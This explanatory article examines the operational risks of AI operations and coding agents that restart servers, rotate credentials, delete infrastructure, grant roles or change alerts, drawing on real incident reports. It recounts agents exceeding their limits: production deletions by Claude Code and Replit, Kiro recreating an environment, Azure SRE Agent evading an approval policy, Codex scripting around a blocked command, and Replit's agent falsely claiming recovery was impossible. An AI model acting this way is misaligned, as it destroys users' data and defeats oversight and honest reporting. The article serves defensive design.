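The same outage shows the risk of replacing machines automatically at a bad time. Credentials for some clusters of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, expired without being renewed. Ordinary automation, not an AI agent, responded by replacing the underlying machines. New machines couldn't start that night, so the clusters got stuck partway through the replacement and customers couldn't query them. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. the next day.

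Automation also removed healthy capacity from some load balancers. New servers entered service before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks although nothing was wrong with them. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks, which is the same kind of protection as a limit on k.

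### The virtual machine that an agent switched off

When Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine after only three of five safety checks, it deallocated the machine, which is more drastic than restarting it. A restart is meant to bring the machine back within minutes. Deallocation gives the machine's hardware back to Azure and leaves the machine off until someone starts it. The machine keeps its normal disks but loses any data on its temporary disk.

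Starting a virtual server again also depends on Azure having suitable hardware free. During the AWS outage, virtual servers that were already running kept working, but new ones failed to start for hours. Anyone who had given up a server that night might have been unable to replace it until the next day.

Microsoft reports that the agent's command took a path its approval policy didn't intercept. A ban on deletion might not have helped either. Microsoft's guide states that the agent never executes commands to delete or remove resources, but deallocating a resource does neither. A team that wants to allow restarts should therefore permit restarts specifically, rather than every operation short of deletion.

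The agent's other mistake was to rely on its memory of a similar case once the logs were unavailable. The earlier case could not show whether this machine was in use. Missing logs can even look reassuring, because a machine that sends no log entries looks unused. Microsoft concluded that the agent should have stopped and called a person. It is now building a separate guard that considers the quality of the evidence when assessing an action's risk.

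A completed check can also go out of date. The AWS outage started when a program confirmed that its list of server addresses was newer than the one in use, and then was delayed for a long time. By the time it applied its list, another program had installed a newer one, which the first program overwrote. An agent that counts healthy replicas and then waits ten minutes for approval has the same problem, so it should count them again just before the restart.

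### Kubernetes disruption budgets

Kubernetes can enforce part of the capacity limit. It runs each copy of a program in a unit called a pod, and when a pod disappears, it normally starts a replacement. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes the pod disruption budget, which a team can set to limit how many of an application's pods may be down at once because of deliberate actions such as maintenance. If an application has five pods and its budget requires four, Kubernetes allows one eviction and refuses a second until a replacement is ready. For a database with three replicas, a budget that requires two protects the quorum.

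In the documentation's example, an administrator wants to reboot three servers, each running one pod of the same application, with a budget that requires two pods. Emptying the first server works at once. If the administrator tries to empty the second before the replacement pod is ready, the command waits. An AI agent would also have to wait, however confident it was in its diagnosis.

However, the budget applies only to requests made through Kubernetes' Eviction API, and an agent can restart a pod in other ways.

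| Method | Does the budget limit it? |
|---|---|
| Evict the pod | Yes |
| Delete the pod directly | No |
| Change the application's template, so that Kubernetes replaces every pod | No, the application's own update settings apply |
| Kill the process inside the pod | No |

The gap is large because the standard command for restarting a whole application, `kubectl rollout restart`, changes the template. By default, Kubernetes then keeps at least three-quarters of the pods available, so no more than two of ten can be unavailable at once. That default is reasonable for many services, but the team has to check it separately from the budget. A budget can't prevent crashes or hardware failures either, though Kubernetes counts pods lost this way against the budget before allowing another eviction.

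Kubernetes has separate permissions for evicting and deleting pods, so a team can give its agent only the first. The agent can still bypass the pod disruption budget if it has permission to change the pod template or run commands inside pods.

A disruption budget counts pods but doesn't account for how busy they are. A budget that allows two of checkout's ten pods to be down is safe at 70% utilisation but not at 85%, when the formula allows only one. A budget can also block a useful restart. By default, if too many pods are already unhealthy, Kubernetes blocks evictions until they recover, even if they are the ones that need replacing. The documentation recommends a setting that lets people evict unhealthy pods regardless.

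### When an agent's restart is reasonable

Requiring approval for every restart delays recovery. If one of checkout's ten replicas gets stuck on the sale day and returns errors, about 7 requests fail every second, or about 4,200 in the ten minutes an engineer might need to wake up, log in and approve the restart. For a case this simple, a team could reasonably let the agent restart the replica without approval, within limits that software outside the agent enforces.

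An agent should restart one named replica of a stateless service, meaning a service that stores its lasting data elsewhere. "Restart the slow one" is too vague, because agents in UnderSpecBench often changed the wrong thing when the target was unclear. Restarting a database or message queue needs an engineer, because it can break quorum or start a long catch-up process.

During a restart, the remaining replicas need enough spare capacity to carry the load. If the agent restarts one of checkout's ten replicas, the other nine will run at 78% utilisation, and if another fails during the restart, the remaining eight will run at 87.5%. The agent can therefore go ahead. If the ten replicas were already at 85%, restarting one would bring the rest to 94%, and losing another would overload them, so the agent should ask first.

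The next step is to drain the replica, which stops the errors before any restart because customer requests no longer reach it. The restart is then less urgent, so a separate program has time to save the memory dump and recent logs. If the other nine replicas can carry the load until morning, the agent can leave the faulty one as it is for an engineer to examine.

If several replicas have the same fault, the agent should restart one and wait until it has rejoined and handled real requests for a few minutes. If a changed password or broken configuration file keeps that replica from starting, the shop loses one replica instead of all ten. The agent should not restart the others if the first one doesn't return.

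Repeated restarts also need a limit, such as one restart per replica and three for the whole service each night. A fault that returns after an hour needs a different repair, and each further restart destroys more evidence. Bilal and colleagues include such execution budgets in the safeguards they propose for each level of autonomy. The count has to be stored outside the agent, because a new alert may start a new session that has no record of the earlier restarts.

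If the agent can't find out how many replicas are healthy, how busy they are or whether the last restart worked, it should stop and page the engineer. This rule will delay some restarts that would have helped, especially in large outages that also take down the monitoring. The engineer will have the same gaps in the data, but can call the database team or log in to a replica before restarting anything.

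## Why credential rotation is restricted

Credential rotation replaces a secret with a new one and withdraws the old one. Like a restart, it can stop a healthy service, because any program that still uses the old secret loses access. *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, on Permit.io's blog, puts rotation in the highest of four risk levels for operations agents, along with restarts and deletions. Permit.io sells software for controlling such actions, so it has an interest in rating many of them as high-risk. But rotation has caused large outages even without an AI agent, and an agent that can create credentials can give itself access that lasts beyond its task.

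Companies can't avoid the problem by never rotating, since a stolen credential keeps working until somebody withdraws it.

### The steps of a rotation

Suppose the online shop replaces the password for its orders database. Checkout, the warehouse system and a reporting program all log in with it, which makes them the password's consumers. A safe rotation has five steps:

1. Create a new password.
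2. Install it at the database, so that the database accepts both the new password and the old one.
3. Distribute it to every consumer.
4. Test that the consumers can log in and work with it.
5. Withdraw the old password.

Consumers can't log in if they get the new password before the database accepts it, or if the database drops the old password before they switch.

AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault, automates much of credential rotation with a small program called a rotation function. AWS's *Lambda rotation functions* describes the function's four stages.

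| Stage | What the function does |
|---|---|
| `createSecret` | Generates a password and stores it in the vault with the label `AWSPENDING` |
| `setSecret` | Changes the password in the database |
| `testSecret` | Uses the new password to access the database |
| `finishSecret` | Moves the label `AWSCURRENT` to the new password, and the vault labels the old one `AWSPREVIOUS` |

Consumers normally fetch the current version from the vault, so each gets the new password only at its first fetch after the last stage. None of the four stages checks that consumers have received it.

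The function can change credentials in both the vault and the database, and AWS calls it a "privileged deputy". Before it changes anything, it should check that the current password works and that the old and new versions name the same user and database server. Without these checks, an attacker might use the function to change another account's password.

### One database user or two

AWS's *Lambda function rotation strategies* compares two ways of rotating a database password. Single-user rotation changes the password of one account. The database stops accepting the old password as soon as the rotation function sets the new one. Existing connections stay open, but a consumer that still has the old password can't open a new one.

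AWS considers the risk low because the vault has the new password shortly after the change and a consumer can retry. Retrying only helps if the consumer also fetches the password from the vault again. Barking Iguana's *Rotating the Database Password*, a post on a personal engineering blog, calls this method awkward for large groups of servers that keep a copy of the password.

Alternating-user rotation uses two accounts, here called `shop` and `shop_clone`. The first rotation creates `shop_clone` with a new password and makes it current, while `shop` keeps working. The second changes the password of `shop`, while `shop_clone` keeps working. An old password therefore works for one more rotation period, so with monthly rotation a slow consumer has a month to switch.

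With single-user rotation, the account can usually change its own password, according to AWS's *How to implement single-user secret rotation using Amazon RDS admin credentials*. Alternating-user rotation needs broader privileges. Most database users can't clone themselves, so the function needs an administrator's credential, which the vault holds as a separate secret. An agent that could rewrite this function could therefore use it to control much more than one account.

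The two accounts can also end up with different permissions. If an administrator lets `shop` record refunds but forgets to do the same for `shop_clone`, refunds will fail after the next switch. AWS's ready-made functions wouldn't detect this, because they test the new password only by reading data.

### Consumers that nobody listed

A company can distribute a new credential only to the consumers it knows about. Suppose 40 programs use the shop's password, and whoever draws up the list has a 98% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all of them is:

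0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

The list is complete only about 45% of the time, although it misses fewer than one program on average. For a 95% chance of a complete list, the shop would have to find each program with a probability of about 99.87%. Sharing each credential among fewer programs is easier. With 10 programs and the same 98% chance of finding each one, the list is complete about 82% of the time.

In practice, programs are often left off the list in groups, for instance when one team owns five of them and nobody asked that team. The list would then be complete more often than the formula predicts for the same average number of omissions, but when it was incomplete, more programs would fail together.

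A service that is missed in a credential rotation may keep working for a long time. Maven AGI's *Agent Designer Unreachable* describes a service that the company missed in one rotation. Nobody noticed because the old credential was still valid. The next rotation withdrew that credential, and the service failed. Pingoru's *Agent Designer Unreachable* (2026) dates the outage to 30 March and shows about half an hour between the first notice and the fix. Maven AGI doesn't name an AI agent as a cause. An agent investigating the outage might have blamed the second rotation, although the mistake was in the first.

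Connections opened with the old password can also hide the failure until something cuts them. If a brief network fault cuts them three nights after the rotation, checkout can't reopen them. By then the rotation may be too old to appear in the agent's search of recent changes.

Other programs read their secrets only when they start, so they need a restart to pick up the new password. All the limits on restarts therefore apply to the rotation as well.

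### How long both credentials should work

The overlap is the period in which the old and new credentials both work. Its minimum length depends on the distribution delay, *d*, and the refresh interval, *R*. The distribution delay runs from when the database accepts the new password until every consumer can fetch it. The refresh interval is the longest time any consumer goes between fetches.

In the worst case, that consumer fetches the old password just before the new one becomes available, at time *d*. It won't ask again until *R* later, so:

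minimum overlap = *d* + *R*

Suppose distribution takes 5 minutes. The refresh intervals below are invented for illustration.

| Consumer | Refresh interval | Longest time it may still use the old password |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Warehouse | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Reporting program | 24 hours | 24 hours 5 minutes |

The shop has to keep the old password valid for at least 24 hours and 5 minutes. If it revokes the password after two hours, checkout and the warehouse will keep working and the main dashboards will look healthy. But the reporting program, which runs every hour and fetches the password once a day, could fail for most of the day.

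For a program that reads the password only at start-up, *R* is the time until its next restart, which could be months. The shop should restart it during the overlap. The overlap also needs some margin, because a consumer that fails to reach the vault once will keep the old password for another full interval.

### Cloudflare's storage outage of March 2025

The overlap also doesn't help a consumer that never receives the new credential. Jones describes such a case in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, stores customers' files in a service called R2. A program called the R2 Gateway handles customers' requests and logs in to the storage system with a credential that Cloudflare rotates regularly.

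| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:49 | Engineers create a new credential and keep the old one |
| 20:19 | They install the new one in a development copy of the gateway instead of production |
| 20:37 | They delete the old credential |
| 21:38 | Customers' requests begin to fail |
| 22:36 | Engineers find the mistake |
| 22:45 | They install the new credential in production, and R2 recovers |

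For 1 hour and 7 minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed. More reads would have failed without the copies stored elsewhere in Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare lost no data, but the outage also disrupted other products that depend on R2. For example, customers couldn't upload images or stream live video.

Engineers typed the commands themselves, with no AI agent involved, and left out the option that selects production, so the tool used its default environment. A longer overlap between the old and new credentials would only have postponed the outage, because nothing was going to deliver the new credential to production.

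The engineers were wrong to rely on R2's availability, which looked normal for an hour after the deletion because the deletion took time to spread through the storage system. When requests started failing, they suspected that the new credential was spreading slowly. They created another and installed it in the wrong place too, again leaving out the same option.

Cloudflare now logs the last characters of the ID of the credential its gateway is using. Engineers must match these with the storage system's logs before they delete an old credential. With this check, they would have seen at 20:37 that production was still using the old one. Cloudflare also requires credential rotations to involve at least two people and use its release tool, which enforces the choice of environment.

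An agent could easily have made the same mistake, given how often agents in UnderSpecBench changed the wrong target. But an agent with read-only access could also have helped. The engineers finally found the error in production's release history, which such an agent can check in seconds.

### Why an agent's access adds to the risk

To create a credential, an agent needs permission to grant access, and the credential may outlast that permission. Suppose the shop's agent creates a key for the program that installs releases, and the agent keeps a copy. Because the key belongs to the release program, it still works after the agent's session ends and after an administrator narrows the agent's role. Azure SRE Agent did something similar when it obtained a renewable login to replace its expired token. An attacker who can mislead the agent with planted text might try to get such a key.

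The new credential may also pass through the model. Many services show a new key in the reply to the command that creates it, so an agent that runs the command reads the key. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied add-ons that give agents new abilities. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found, because agent frameworks feed a program's printed output to the model. Once the model has read a key, the key could spread into memory and summaries, and the IT team would need to rotate it again.

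A credential proxy doesn't remove this risk if the agent can still create keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a system that kept reusable credentials away from the agent, but the paper still listed rotation among the areas where risk remains.

Withdrawing a credential may lock out the people who would have to repair the damage. *Notification* (Turscak, 2021) relays Microsoft's preliminary analysis of an outage in Azure Active Directory, the company's login service at the time. Engineers had marked a signing key "retain" because a migration needed it, but a bug caused routine automation to remove it anyway. Applications then stopped trusting logins signed with that key.

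The outage affected Teams, the Azure portal and Azure Key Vault, so an engineer whose company relied on all three could have lost the team chat, the administration page and the password store together. Microsoft restored the published key data after about two hours, but applications had cached the faulty data, and the last applications recovered more than 14 hours after the outage began. An agent could lock itself out in the same way. If it revokes the credential its own proxy uses to reach the control plane, it can't undo the change.

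Finally, logs rarely show every program that uses a credential. A program that runs once a quarter may not appear in 30 days of logs, and neither may a backup system that starts only when the main one fails. If ten programs share an account, the database may record them all under one name. An agent that treats the logs as a complete list is therefore likely to miss some programs, even if it reads every line correctly.

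At Lucidworks, a search software company, a code change left an ordinary cleanup job able to detect only some of each customer's active integrations, which are connections to other software (Lucidworks, 2026). From 5 August, the job treated live integrations as unused and recreated them, which invalidated their credentials. The failures came in irregular bursts and were hard to trace to one cause. Engineers turned the job off on 7 August and deployed a fix five days later. Lucidworks said the problem affected only a handful of its search customers.

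### A stolen credential left in place

The same wrong belief, that a credential was unused, led to an intrusion at Cloudflare in 2023. That October, attackers broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to rotate them all. It missed one access token and three service accounts because it mistakenly believed nobody used them, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas.

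An intruder started trying the stolen credentials on 14 November, nearly four weeks after the Okta break-in, and was reading Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database the next day. On 16 November the intruder used one of the stolen accounts to create a new one that looked like an ordinary employee's, so withdrawing the stolen credentials would no longer have been enough to keep the intruder out. The intruder later got into the source code system and copied 76 repositories to another Cloudflare server. Cloudflare assumed the repositories had been stolen.

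An automatic alert revealed the intrusion on 23 November. Cloudflare disabled the stolen account 35 minutes later, but needed another 48 minutes to find and disable the fake employee's account. Although it reported no effect on customer data or systems, it rotated more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and rebooted every machine in its global network. The main effort lasted until 5 January.

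If the four credentials really had been unused, revoking them would have broken nothing. Not knowing whether a credential is in use is a reason to delay a routine revocation, but a poor reason to leave a stolen credential active.

Many organisations leave exposed credentials active. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found 1,748 working credentials on public websites and notified as many of the owners as they could. Within two weeks, exposures on web pages fell by 50%, but the number of working credentials fell by only about 26%. After nearly six months, about 56% still worked. Anyone who copied a key before it was removed from a page can use it for as long as it works.

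Demir and colleagues suggest that owners may not rotate a key because they think removing it is enough, or because it serves several purposes and is hard to replace. GitGuardian gives more weight to the second reason, and argues that teams don't rotate secrets because they fear outages. The outages at Cloudflare and Maven AGI make that fear reasonable.

### Emergency rotation

After a leak, a long overlap also gives the thief more time. The shop's routine rotation would leave a stolen database password working for at least another 24 hours. If engineers withdraw it at once and need five minutes to get the new one to checkout, about 9,000 requests fail at the usual 30 a second. Engineers should normally accept this short outage, because a thief with a working password could copy or delete every order in five minutes.

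The incident instructions in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) begin with stopping the agent's task, then revoking or rotating the credential. The next steps are preserving the evidence and tracing where the credential went. Responders should delete it from files and logs only after that, because deleting it earlier could destroy the record of who had access. The evidence contains the credential, so few people should be able to open it.

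Credentials need to be rotated in test systems as well as in production. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) points out that build tools can copy one credential into every environment. If the organization replaces it only in production, a thief who found it in staging still has access.

Alternating-user rotation also leaves a leaked password for `shop` valid after the next rotation, which only switches consumers to `shop_clone`. The database rejects the leaked password only after a second rotation, which will break any consumer that missed the first.

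Sometimes a company has to rotate credentials because of a supplier's mistake. In April 2026, hackers entered the internal systems of Vercel, a web hosting company, through a compromised AI tool. According to OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), cryptocurrency developers responded by rotating their API keys. A customer in that position may know little about what the intruder saw, so it makes sense to replace every key the supplier held.

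Temporarily blocking one client can be less disruptive than withdrawing a credential that many programs share. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a small lab system that applies such a block when a decoy server raises an alarm. In one test, the system refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds, even though the attacker had a valid token. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. These are single measurements on a mock service, so they don't show how the system would perform under real traffic.

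The lab also used fake credentials as bait, on the theory that only an intruder would use one. In another run, a legitimate AI agent chose the bait even though it already had the correct key, and the system blocked the agent. Ghifiardi therefore recommends narrow responses that are easy to reverse, such as the experiment's 15-minute block. If an operations agent is allowed to contain a suspected leak by itself, letting it impose a temporary block is safer than letting it withdraw credentials.

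### A fixed job that the agent can request

The usual compromise lets the agent prepare a rotation but leaves handling the credential to a fixed program that engineers have tested. When the agent detects that a key has leaked or is about to expire, it lists the key's known consumers from settings, code and login records, then calls the program to rotate the key. The program creates and installs the new value under its own identity, and the agent sees only whether each stage succeeded.

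This fits AWS's advice that only automation should generate and rotate secret values. AWS's *Rotation by Lambda function* explains that Secrets Manager logs the state of each rotation, so an agent can follow progress without reading the secret. Engineers still have to check what the rotation function itself writes to its logs, because if it prints the new password for debugging, an agent that reads those logs will get the password.

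The agent should be able to name the secret but not edit the program or choose a different target. Even a simple request can have a dangerous default. AWS's *RotateSecret* starts the rotation immediately unless the caller includes a setting that makes Secrets Manager only test the rotation configuration. The missing option at Cloudflare was the same kind of problem. Giving the agent separate commands for "test" and "rotate" can prevent it.

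Withdrawal of the old credential then waits at an approval gate, where an action stops until an authorised person permits it. Where the gate belongs depends on the rotation method. With single-user rotation, the new password replaces the old one immediately, so the person has to approve the change before the program makes it. With alternating users, the old password keeps working until the next rotation, so that rotation is the one that needs approval. If the service accepts two keys at once, the program can install and distribute the new key first and ask for approval only before it withdraws the old one.

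Permit.io's example policy is stricter and requires approval for the whole rotation. The approver must be the service's owner or the person leading the incident response, have logged in with a second factor within the past 15 minutes, and have a change ticket.

The approver also needs evidence that the old credential is no longer in use. The service that checks credentials can provide this evidence if its logs identify the credential used for each request. For the shop's database password, the logs should show no logins with the old password for at least 24 hours, or longer if a program that runs monthly might still use it. They should also show a login with the new password from every consumer on the list, because a program that is switched off won't log in with the old password even if it hasn't been updated. Connections that are already open need a separate check because they produce no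 new logins.

If an unknown program is still using the old password, the agent can try to find the program's owner while the rotation is on hold. In a routine rotation, an extra day does little harm. After a leak, the unknown login may be the thief's, so the engineer should revoke the password without waiting to find out.

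## Deletion, access rights, backups and monitoring settings

Revoking a credential by mistake can lock out the people who would have to restore it. Companies commonly withhold several other actions from operations agents for similar reasons. Some can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Others remove the means of noticing or repairing a mistake. For example, if an agent silences an alert and its next change breaks checkout, nobody will get paged.

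These two problems make each other worse. Many services keep deleted or overwritten data for a limited time, the recovery window. A company can get the data back if:

time to notice + time to respond < recovery window

Suppose the online shop keeps seven days of backups, and an agent deletes refund records that the accountants read once a month. If they notice 12 days later, every remaining backup will date from after the deletion. Silencing an alert can make a recoverable mistake permanent by delaying its discovery, and changing the backup settings can do the same by shortening the recovery window.

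### Deleting data and infrastructure

Operations teams delete things all the time, because unused servers cost money and full disks cause outages. But before an agent deletes anything, it has to know exactly what the command will remove and that nobody needs it.

The course website DataTalks.Club lost its production system this way on 26 February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, blames himself in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. He was using a coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed there.

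Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that ran the course platform, although Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate. He was using a new laptop, and the state file was still on his old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to create everything again.

Grigorev stopped Terraform and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the new state file with the one that listed the production system. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev hadn't noticed that the state file had been replaced, and he let the agent continue. The command deleted the database, network, servers and load balancers behind two and a half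 years of students' work.

In a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. He had also switched off the permission prompts, so the agent could run commands without his approval. A prompt showing only `terraform destroy` might not have helped, because he thought the command was safe. A list of the resources it would delete, which Terraform can print in advance, would have been more useful.

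The deletion also removed the database's snapshots, which Grigorev had expected to restore. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS then found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows.

An agent can do most of the preparation for a deletion without permission to delete. It can list resources that look unused, with their cost and last use, and leave the decision to an engineer. It can often stop a server instead of deleting it, if the team allows that. If a disk fills up at night, it can request a larger one instead of erasing old logs. Microsoft blocks deletion commands in Azure SRE Agent and directs users to the Azure website. The agent can also open a work item for whoever has to make the deletion.

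Blocking particular commands is a weaker safeguard than withholding permission to delete. Grigorev told Rootly about a Twitter post about someone who had blocked the agent Codex from using a common deletion command. Codex reportedly wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. The story is second-hand, but it describes an easy workaround for any agent that can write code.

### Replit's shared database

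Replit lets people build apps by describing them in ordinary language. In July 2025, its coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes, and had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software enforced it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app also used the same database for previews, testing and production. The agent therefore didn't need special access to reach live data.

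When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. A backup existed, and he recovered the data. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature, while SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. A user who believes a false statement like this could let the recovery window pass and lose the data permanently. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future.

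The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for what it considered a quickly made pet project. The app was a demo, according to heise online, though it contained real data. The technical problem would have been the same in a larger business.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from production ones. Replit now prevents the agent from modifying the production database. For most apps, the agent can still inspect production data through a read-only copy, which may be slightly out of date.

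The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, Replit also removes it from production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The user has to read the warning carefully, because a renamed column loses its data unless the user confirms the rename.

### Rebuilding an environment

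An environment is the set of servers, settings and data stores that one copy of an application runs on. Rebuilding it means deleting the whole set and creating it again, usually from code. This can fix faults caused by years of unrecorded manual changes. But the service is down until the new environment works, and the rebuild loses anything the code doesn't describe, including data without a backup.

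AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, had an interruption in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

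Amazon rejected that explanation the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and wrote that the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or manual work. The interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that AI tools were involved by coincidence.

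The Financial Times reported a second incident, which The Decoder said involved Amazon Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is partly about where in the company it happened.

The two accounts of the Cost Explorer interruption are compatible on the main facts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted an environment. If it did, the role's permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer might not have chosen to.

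The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, while Amazon sells Kiro and has a commercial reason to defend it. Neither account includes the agent's instructions or a log of its commands, which would help show how much of the decision was the agent's. Amazon's main new safeguard, mandatory peer review for production access, makes sense under either explanation.

A safer way to rebuild is to create a second environment beside the first. The agent could prepare and test it, and an engineer could then move customers across and delete the old environment a few days later. The company pays for both environments in the meantime. The database needs separate treatment, because a copy made at noon won't contain orders that customers place after that.

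### Access, barriers and recovery in the three incidents

| Incident | Permission held | Missing barrier | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Could delete the whole production system on AWS | A separate Terraform setup, deletion protection and an independent backup | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
| Replit | Could change the app's only database | Separate test and production databases, and an enforced freeze | Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said it was impossible |
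| Cost Explorer | An engineer's role with broader permissions than expected | Mandatory peer review for production access | The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |

All three cases involved coding agents rather than dedicated operations products. The PocketOS agent had found a token that nobody meant to give it, but these agents could already change production. Grigorev and Lemkin both gave their agents written limits, but these did not prevent the deletions.

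The data survived at DataTalks.Club and Replit because copies existed that the agent hadn't destroyed. Grigorev didn't know about his until AWS found it.

### Granting roles and changing access policy

Permission problems cause many faults. A new release of the checkout service might fail because its account can't read a storage folder. The fastest fix is often to give that account a broad role, and an agent trying to end the outage quickly may suggest it.

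Companies restrict role grants because almost every other limit on an agent depends on its permissions. If the shop's agent can grant itself a role, it can get access to the password vault, the backups or the command that deletes checkout. It could do this without bad intentions, since an agent that receives an "access denied" message may treat the missing permission as a fault to fix.

Permissions granted by mistake also tend to last because, unlike missing permissions, they cause no errors for somebody to investigate. They may stay in place for years until an attacker or another agent uses them.

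Microsoft lets Azure SRE Agent run the command for assigning roles. In Autonomous mode, unlike Review mode, the agent doesn't wait for approval, so the main protection is the limit on its own identity's permissions. An identity with Azure's "Contributor" role can manage most resources but can't assign roles, while one with the "Owner" role can do both. AWS leaves identity and access services out of its ready-made policy for agent changes.

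An agent can also gain an administrator's permissions indirectly, by starting a server with an administrator's role attached and running commands on it. AWS requires a separate permission, `iam:PassRole`, to attach the role, and a team can limit that permission to a few harmless roles. By default, Kubernetes stops an account from granting permissions it doesn't have.

The agent can report which account was refused, which operation the account tried and the smallest permission that would allow it, instead of granting access. It can also write the policy change for an engineer to check and apply. If a recent release removed the permission, the agent can propose rolling that release back. Either way, checkout may stay broken until someone is awake. Engineers can shorten the delay by preparing a narrow, self-expiring emergency role in advance.

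### Altering backups

An agent asked to cut costs may find that old backups take up a lot of storage. Deleting them, or keeping new ones for less time, reduces the bill without causing any errors, so the damage appears only when someone needs a copy that no longer exists.

By default, Replit lets users restore a production database to any second in the past seven days. Users can also shorten this window to six hours or turn the feature off. With a six-hour window, if an agent deleted a shop's orders at midnight, staff who arrived at eight could recover them only from another backup.

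Restoring a backup can destroy data too. Suppose a faulty release damages some of the shop's orders at 3 a.m., and at noon the agent restores the database to its state just before the release. The restore repairs the damaged orders but deletes nine hours of new ones. Replit warns users that after a restore they can go back to an earlier point but not forward to a later one.

If the agent restores anything at all, it should therefore restore it into a new database. An engineer can then replace only the damaged records in the live database with the restored copies. The agent can also check that backups finished, compare their sizes with those of earlier backups and ask for an extra backup before a risky change.

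A backup that nobody has restored may not work. Since the deletion, Grigorev has had a program create a new database from each night's backup, run a simple query on it and then stop the database to save money. Creating the copy takes 20 to 30 minutes. An operations agent could read the test result and report a failure. A simple query only shows that the database opens, so it would be useful to also check for missing data by comparing the number of recent orders in the restored and live databases.

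### Silencing alerts and shortening log retention

Engineers silence alerts for good reasons, such as planned maintenance, but an agent told to resolve an alert can clear it without fixing the problem for customers. In the shop's database incident, requests were waiting 12 seconds. If the alert fires at 2 seconds, the agent could clear it by raising the threshold to 15, and customers would still wait 12 seconds.

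Silencing an alert also hides later faults. Suppose checkout fails completely at 3 a.m. while 30 requests a second are arriving. If an alert reaches an engineer who fixes the fault in five minutes, about 9,000 requests fail. If the agent has silenced the alert and nobody notices the fault until 8 a.m., about 540,000 fail by then.

Log retention, the length of time a company keeps its logs, matters more after an incident than during one. Shortening it from 90 days to 7 saves storage but may erase the only evidence of when a fault began or which records an intruder read. The audit log needs the strictest protection because it records the agent's actions. An agent that can shorten that log's retention could erase the evidence of its own mistake while only trying to save money.

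Teams can easily give an agent control over alerts by accident, because even Azure SRE Agent's "Reader" level includes it. An agent can reduce noise without that control. For example, it can summarize 50 related alerts in one message while the originals stay active. It can also propose silencing an alert, giving the alert's exact name, a reason and an end time. A team might let it silence one staging alert for an hour without approval, provided that separate software enforces the limit and the silence appears in the team's chat. The agent can also suggest moving old logs to cheaper storage instead of deleting them.

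### Changing routing, DNS or firewall rules

Routing determines the path network traffic takes. DNS translates names, such as a shop's web address, into its servers' numerical addresses. Firewall rules determine which connections a system accepts. A wrong change to any of them can cut off many healthy services at once, as in the AWS outage of October 2025, which began with a DNS fault.

The shop's agent can also make a network change that blocks the connection to the control plane. Neither the agent nor an engineer using the same connection can then reverse the change. Monitoring may lose contact at the same moment, so the team can't see which services are still working.

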